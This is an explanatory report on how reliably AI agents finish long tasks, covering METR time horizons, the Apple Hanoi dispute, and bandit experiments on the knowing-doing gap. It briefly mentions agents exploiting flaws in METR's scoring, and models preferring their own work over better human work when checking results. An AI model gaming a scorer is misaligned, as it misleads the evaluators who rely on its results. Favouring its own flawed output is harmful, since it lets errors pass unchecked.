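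Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a similar test in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of the games in which it had no failed actions, but only 6.7% of those in which failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Differences in difficulty would produce this pattern too, since harder games cause more failed actions and are won less often. The researchers therefore continued unfinished games from the same position, with the same number of actions left, after inserting either one to three failed actions or neutral turns of the same length into the record.

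| Inserted turns | Failed actions: change in success | Neutral turns: change in success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The inserted failures lowered the score by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. With three inserted turns, about two-thirds of the loss came from the added length alone. Self-conditioning is therefore real in this game but modest, and most of the gap between 40.1% and 6.7% probably has other causes. The inserted actions also changed nothing in the game itself, whereas a real mistake can leave an object in the wrong place as well as an error in the record. The test covers one small model, so the effect on a leading model could be different.

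### Apple's puzzles and their critics

A much more public dispute about long tasks began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move in a single answer, without tools.

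"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy fell to almost zero with eight, which take 255. Giving the models a correct algorithm made no meaningful difference. As the puzzles grew past a certain size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. The paper concluded that such models fail to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

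The simple formula predicts some of this collapse. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that got 99% of moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. But a constant error rate can't explain the whole drop. At the same error rate per move, a model that solved five disks 95% of the time would still solve eight disks 66% of the time.

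Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that this doesn't explain failures at eight or nine disks, but suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

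The revised version of Apple's paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. It also responds to the objection that models were merely abbreviating their answers by reporting where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks, this was typically around move 40 or 50 of 255, and abbreviation alone would not explain an illegal move that early. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. They ran ten trials for each size.

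Lawsen's second and more damaging objection was that the original paper counted models' answers to unsolvable puzzles as failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's revised version drops these cases and notes that the models it tested mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

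Not all reasoning models failed in this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and most were correct, though he ran only a few trials. This suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could have devised it, because the program is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure a model's ability to follow logical steps by itself, which tools would hide.

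Having the model write a short program is the better way to move the disks, but an agent can't handle a conversation with a customer that way. It has to get each step right as it comes, so the Hanoi results still matter. Reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in following a procedure they had been given, long before they ran out of tokens. Sinha and colleagues regard this as a failure of execution rather than reasoning.

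In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines which earlier text each new token draws on, and that the model produces a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. A formula based on this idea, with two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of three models on many repetitive tasks, though it deviated on some.

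In the Hanoi results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so the same early moves seem to have been harder in the longer puzzle, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

### Are errors spread evenly?

Zhao tested whether models make more mistakes on the same steps when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, worked through chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got its first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain continued to 96 steps than when it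 stopped at 48.

For Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. The model also made errors more often later in the chain. At a constant error rate, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24, but in the first experiment the measured rate was about 50 percentage points lower. When the model received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. An agent at work could restart this way only if something had checked the intermediate result.

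These were calculations without any environment to act in, so the effect may differ in size for agents. Reasoning before answering protected models from the effects of their earlier wrong totals in the running-sum test, but these results show that it doesn't keep the error rate constant.

Errors can also concentrate on particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) asked models for each move of a puzzle in a separate request that showed only the strategy and the current position, so the models saw no earlier mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap sides, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps once there were 12 or more pieces on each side. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 pieces on each side.

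On these hard steps, a model tended to make the same wrong move each time. Voting among several attempts works well when errors are rare and random, but it selects the wrong move when most attempts repeat it. With voting at every step, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. The hard steps differed from one model to another, so the difficulty probably comes more from the models than from the puzzle. Correct earlier work can evidently help a model, just as earlier errors can hurt it. GPT-5.2 could solve some hard steps after several correct moves in the same reply, but not when it had to start from them.

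The average success rate per step doesn't determine how often an agent finishes a task. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it finishes 37% of its runs. An agent that always gets the same step wrong and the other 99 right has the same average but never finishes. Agents finish more often when their errors are concentrated in a few runs. If 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors, all in the same ten runs, the other 90 runs finish.

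## How long a task can an agent be trusted to finish?

METR measures whole tasks instead of counting steps. It gives agents tasks of very different lengths, records which ones they finish, and summarizes the results as a time horizon. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of rising horizons soon became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often post the chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

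### From human working time to a curve

Most published horizons come from a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from about a second to up to 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task has clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

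Agents attempt each task several times, typically six to eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. METR then fits a *logistic curve* to each agent's results. The curve falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. When t equals h, the formula gives ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent completes 91% of tasks that are a tenth as long as h and 9% of tasks that are ten times as long. With β = 0.6, the figures are 80% and 20%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones.

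Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success probability p:

T_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β). An agent with a small β can have a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, since people could divide them up. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

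A model can always complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and never complete others. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been only about 60% if a task's length alone determined a model's chance of success and each run were independent.

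Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an agent can do. A user who has learned to recognize those tasks could hand over some that are much longer than the 80% horizon. A new user who knows only how long a task would take a person has to rely on the curve.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

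### Does the one-third prediction hold?

If an agent's chance of failing stayed constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the ratio is about 10%, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. A METR statistical note from spring 2026 gives the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The table extends the two curves to other success rates for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

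| Success rate | METR's curve with β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The 99% figures are calculated, and no one has measured them. GPT-5 also fell short of the prediction. When METR released the result, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. This was 18% of its 50% horizon.

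Some of the shortfall comes from the way METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten the whole fit. To measure the effect, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to about a quarter.

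Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. METR's tentative correction for them would lower the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, which would make the 80% horizon 17% of the 50% horizon. The real ratio is therefore probably higher than 10%, and might even be a third.

Even a much lower ratio wouldn't show that the failure rate changes within a task, since the mixture of easy and hard tasks that Zhao pointed out could also produce it. But a user who chooses tasks by length will get both easy and hard ones, so for that user the one-third rule is too optimistic about Opus 4.6, and a tenth is a safer guide.

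The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted models' results on a collection of math problems with both METR's logistic curve and an exponential curve, which assumes a constant failure rate. The two curves gave similar rankings and similar horizons.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's estimates for strong models have very wide ranges. Its estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

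A handful of tasks can change a leading model's horizon by hours. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks that involve optimizing a program or model, work that Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at. METR regards the scores as legitimate, although the drop could be a sign of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

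Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times are perhaps a bigger problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise tends to make the longest tasks seem longer than they are, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its length was overestimated. Capping task lengths at eight hours reduces recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

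METR's professionals also come to each task with little background. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so METR's two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

Other critics think the horizons are too short, because METR doesn't compare agents with people on equal terms. An agent's failures lower its score, but METR leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates the average time people take on a task. Suppose three people try a task, two finish in four hours, and the third gives up after ten. METR would record four hours, but the task is evidently harder than that for a typical person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28–47%.

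This correction seems fair for comparing agents with people, but it matters less to an employer who wants to know how often the agent will finish. It is also smaller than some of the other uncertainties. In the same analysis, if the human times were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The growth rate of the horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Each of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the *doubling time* (the time it takes the best models' horizon to double) by less than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which would distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not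 test for this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time of the time horizon for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from the oldest models, because the horizons of two GPT-4 versions dropped by 35% and 57%.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. This is roughly right over the whole range. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' successes and failures, and found that human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

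Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for models. They found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes three. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both improvements are tenfold on METR's chart. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 scores they used.

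The reanalysis changed estimates most for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a measure of each model's ability without reference to minutes or hours, and after rescaling, it was almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

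The same problem could return with longer tasks. The difference in difficulty between a task that takes a person 30 hours and one that takes 300 may not match the difference between 3 hours and 30. If much of a long task is routine, the extra hours may add little difficulty for agents, and the horizon would then jump without much change in ability.

### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Agents had already done, though imperfectly, some very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. The researcher doubted that METR could create software tasks long enough to keep up.

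METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months.

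A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times the horizon of Opus 4.6. The 40-hour figure is presumably a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures. If the 80% horizon is still between 10% of the 50% horizon, as for Opus 4.6, and 18%, as for GPT-5, it would be four to seven hours. That is less than a working day, and it applies to tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check.

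Models did much worse on METR's new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is probably because developers train models heavily by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding and math. This method is hard to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability study with Rabanser, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But work that needs judgment may also be hard to score fairly. Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a proposed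 evaluation is useful, and METR's staff may hold designs to a standard that many people would also fail to meet.

### Unassisted success at OpenAI

Developers now record how often agents finish work that their own researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that agents succeeded without help on 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

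Success rates vary widely between types of work, which the average does not show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, in which they watch over a model while it is being trained, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. A single time horizon for "research" would be misleading for both. A researcher could reasonably leave an agent to watch a training run if someone else would notice a missed problem, but should expect to finish most complex inference coding tasks by hand.

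Two months earlier, in the first of its *Research acceleration* reports, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon, particularly if it had help with the long ones.

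### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested agents on jobs its staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, with six models and 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The agents had to gather background and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

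These scores include partial credit for each requirement the work meets, so they are not success rates. A model can score 65% without producing anything Epoch AI would publish.

The second round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

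In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness when an agent checks its own results, because it may well approve a draft that a colleague would reject.

About eleven tasks from one small organization aren't enough to estimate a success rate for office work in general. Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and some employers would accept less. Still, the tasks were ordinary for the people who set them, and a model that can finish week-long software engineering tasks half the time did not fully meet the standard on any of them.

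### Do these results contradict METR's chart?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate how long a task agents can finish in real work. He compares internal results from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of what METR's method would give for the same models, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tidy tasks, which a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messy.

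Naam also gives a much larger ratio for OpenAI, 133, by comparing its internal figure with the best model from any company on September 1. He estimates that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which looks too high. METR's update puts the leading models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours, so his estimate is two-thirds of that, and the 80% horizons METR has measured have been a far smaller fraction of the 50% ones.

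The ratio of 33 is more plausible. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes at OpenAI, and 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is within the four to seven hours implied by METR's update.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with METR's 40 hours. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that OpenAI's internal curve is about as shallow as METR's curve for Opus 4.6 and that tasks of the same nominal length are much harder in real work. The direction of the difference is consistent with what METR reports. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

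Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the chart suggests. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. But the rise in success from 23% to 46% since March suggests faster growth. With a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would have to grow almost sixfold to produce that rise, doubling about every three months. With β = 1, it would have to grow nearly threefold, doubling about every five months. Both findings could be true if most of the growth came before June, or if agents have become much better at tasks they complete about half the time but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

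One reply to Naam is that the tasks have changed. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work as the agents improve. If a two-hour task in October is harder than a two-hour task in June, the success rate understates the progress. This is a good reason to distrust the growth rate, but it does less to explain the size of the gap. Researchers who know an agent's weaknesses can also avoid giving it tasks it is likely to fail, which would make its internal record look better.

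Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that no one could complete, but some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher, for example, often doesn't know in advance whether a piece of code can be made faster. Even a few impossible tasks would greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If one task in ten were impossible, whatever its length, Opus 4.6 would have to complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Based on its curve, its 80% horizon would fall from 71 minutes to about 22, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to about eight. If one task in five were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

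Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap at 80%, but much less of it at 50%, where METR's figure is still almost 20 times OpenAI's. Critics have also questioned using the Epoch index to estimate horizons, and have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

The two sides also define task length and success differently. METR counts the hours a contractor who has never seen the project would need. If OpenAI counts the hours needed by its own researchers, who know the code, then a three-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's contractor a day or more, which would explain part of the gap. A METR run succeeds if it passes an automatic check, while a researcher may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. METR later found that agents perform substantially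 worse when their output is judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

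## Why do agents fail to act on what they have worked out?

An agent shows a knowing-doing gap when it works out the right action but takes a different one. This gap is hard to measure in customer service or research, where people can disagree about which action was right, so the clearest measurements come from a gambling problem simple enough that a formula gives a good choice at every step.

### The multi-armed bandit and the UCB rule

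A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with an unknown average payout. The player has a limited number of pulls and wants the largest total payout. Each pull gives information about only one arm, so the player must divide the pulls between learning about uncertain arms (exploration) and using the arm that looks best so far (exploitation).

*Regret* is the reward a player loses by comparison with always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average payout and μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm chosen at pull t, the regret over T pulls is

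Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)) ]

A *greedy* player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average so far. Suppose one arm pays $1 on 60% of pulls and four others pay $1 on 40%. If the best arm pays nothing on its first pull and at least one other arm pays on its first, the player never returns to the best arm, because its average stays at zero while the other arm's average stays above zero. This happens in 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, of games. From then on, the player earns an average of 20 cents less per pull than the best arm would pay.

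The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average:

score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. An untried arm has an infinite score, so UCB begins by trying every arm. After ten pulls of three arms, the scores might look like this:

| Arm | Pulls | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
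|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| Third | 1 | 0.2 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

A greedy player pulls the first arm, but UCB pulls the third because a single poor result is weak evidence of how good that arm is. If the third arm returns 0.2 again, its score drops to 1.75, and UCB next pulls the second arm, which now scores 2.05.

A standard statistical inequality determines the size of the bonus. For payouts between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴, or one in 10,000 after ten pulls. An arm with a low score is therefore very unlikely to be the best. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, so going from 100 pulls to 1,000 adds about as much regret as going from 10 to 100. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) explains that no method can beat logarithmic growth in the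 long run.

### Early failures to explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the other four each paid out 40%. The prompt described the problem and listed the results so far, and the model chose the next button.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never tried it again in more than 60% of its 500-press runs. Other combinations of model and prompt pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

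Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the wording, the presentation of the results, the randomness of the model's output and whether it reasoned before answering. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason, and replaced the raw list of results with each button's number of presses and average payout. GPT-4 failed with the same prompt without the summary. A program can easily write such a summary for five buttons, but summarizing is much harder when the agent rarely faces the same choice twice. Most of these tests had only 10 or 20 runs per combination, too few to compare total payouts, so they looked for signs of long-term failure instead.

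BALROG, a benchmark that Paglieri and colleagues released in the same year, tests models on games. According to Epoch AI, a run in a simple game such as BabyAI scores 100 if the model finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, while the score in NetHack, a long dungeon game, depends on how deep the model gets and how much experience its character gains. Models had some success in the simpler games and struggled in NetHack, especially when they had to play from images. A low score in NetHack could come from poor exploration, poor planning or misreading the screen. But Paglieri's team also saw models describe the consequences of an action correctly and then fail to use that knowledge when choosing.

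### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Schmied and colleagues studied why models do badly at such problems, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the arms were coloured buttons and each game lasted 50 pulls.

The most common problem was *greediness*. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten pulls and then kept returning to buttons that had given high rewards. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, all three tried only 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest model tried only 45%.

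The smallest model also had a *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat the most frequent action in its history. Schmied and colleagues built histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row, and counted how often the model chose it again even though another action had paid better. At high repetition, the smallest model chose the repeated action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest, which chose greedily instead.

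To measure the knowing-doing gap, the researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did in 87% of cases. Yet when its reasoning was correct, it took the greedy action 58% of the time and the best action only 21%.

The researchers defined the greedy action here as the button with the highest UCB score among those already tried. Once the model has tried every button, this is also the best action, and they counted it as best rather than greedy. The 58% therefore includes only steps at which the model still had at least one untried button but pressed one it had already tried. At those steps UCB required pressing an untried button, which takes no difficult arithmetic to work out because untried buttons always have the highest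 score.

Greedy play can be sensible in a short game. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had less regret after 50 pulls than UCB, which uses its first 20 pulls to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game and expect UCB to do better in a longer one. But the model in the gap test was told to follow UCB, so its greedy choices departed from its own calculation whether or not they worked better.

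### What reinforcement learning changed

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by letting it act and strengthening whatever leads to higher rewards. Schmied's team applied it to the two smaller models, rewarding them for payouts in the game and penalizing answers that contained no valid action. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and training adjusted both the reasoning and the action.

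| Test | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: smallest model repeats the most frequent action (up to ten repetitions) | 70% | 35% |
| Exploration bonus added to reinforcement learning: share of buttons tried | 50% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning: average tic-tac-toe result against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning: average tic-tac-toe result against a near-perfect program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

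Reinforcement learning also lowered regret and raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. At first it had the opposite effect, and exploration improved only later in training. This is a known hazard of the method, because a model that finds a fairly good button early gets rewarded for pressing it again and has little reason to look for a better one. The *exploration bonus* counters this by giving the model an extra point during training whenever it presses a button for the first time.

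Schmied and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models barely beat a random player at tic-tac-toe. After training, even the smallest Gemma model beat a random player easily and drew with a strong search program. But without a list of legal moves in the prompt, its average score against the random player was 0.45 instead of 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

The largest improvement in the bandit games came from forcing the models to try every button once before choosing freely, which required no training. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB. It could evidently pick a good button from the results, but it did not collect enough results on its own.

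Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap directly only in the largest model and trained only the two smaller ones. Their evidence is that the trained models explored more and lost less reward. They did not measure whether training made the models act on correct calculations more often.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap has narrowed for models that reason before they act, but it remains in tasks with noisy information. Nobody seems to have repeated Schmied's test on the strongest models of late 2026.

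*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test, but on two small models and with three arms. Qwen 2.5-7B identified the right arm in only 13.7% of steps, and then chose it 41.6% of the time. PaperGuide-7B, a model developed for reading scientific papers, did slightly better, identifying the right arm in 16.5% of steps and then choosing it 50.3% of the time. Random choice would be right 33% of the time, so a correct calculation had only a modest influence on what either model did.

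Larger models show a clearer change in decisions about tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task needed an outside tool and separately checked whether they called one. Every task in this part of the test did need a tool. The study measured how often a model judged correctly that a tool was needed but didn't call it, minus how often it called the tool despite judging that it wasn't needed. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version that reasons at length first. The reasoning version therefore no longer erred mainly towards inaction, though both kinds of mismatch could still have been common.

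*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a harder test that puts four recent models in charge of restocking an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions can change, including port congestion, a supplier's health and the level of demand. The agent sees noisy signs of them, such as the time ships wait for a berth. Each week it orders stock and writes down what it thinks is happening. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each missed sale costs $20.

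The researchers compare an agent's total cost with the costs of two programs:

skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference)

The simple program restocks to a fixed level regardless of warning signs. The reference program uses the same weekly observations as the agent to estimate what is happening, then simulates the likely results of its options. On one run, the simple program incurred costs of $9,101, the reference program $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude Sonnet 5 a skill of 0.26.

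| Model | Hidden problems named | Correctly diagnosed weeks that still ended out of stock | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 34% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 24% | −0.13 |
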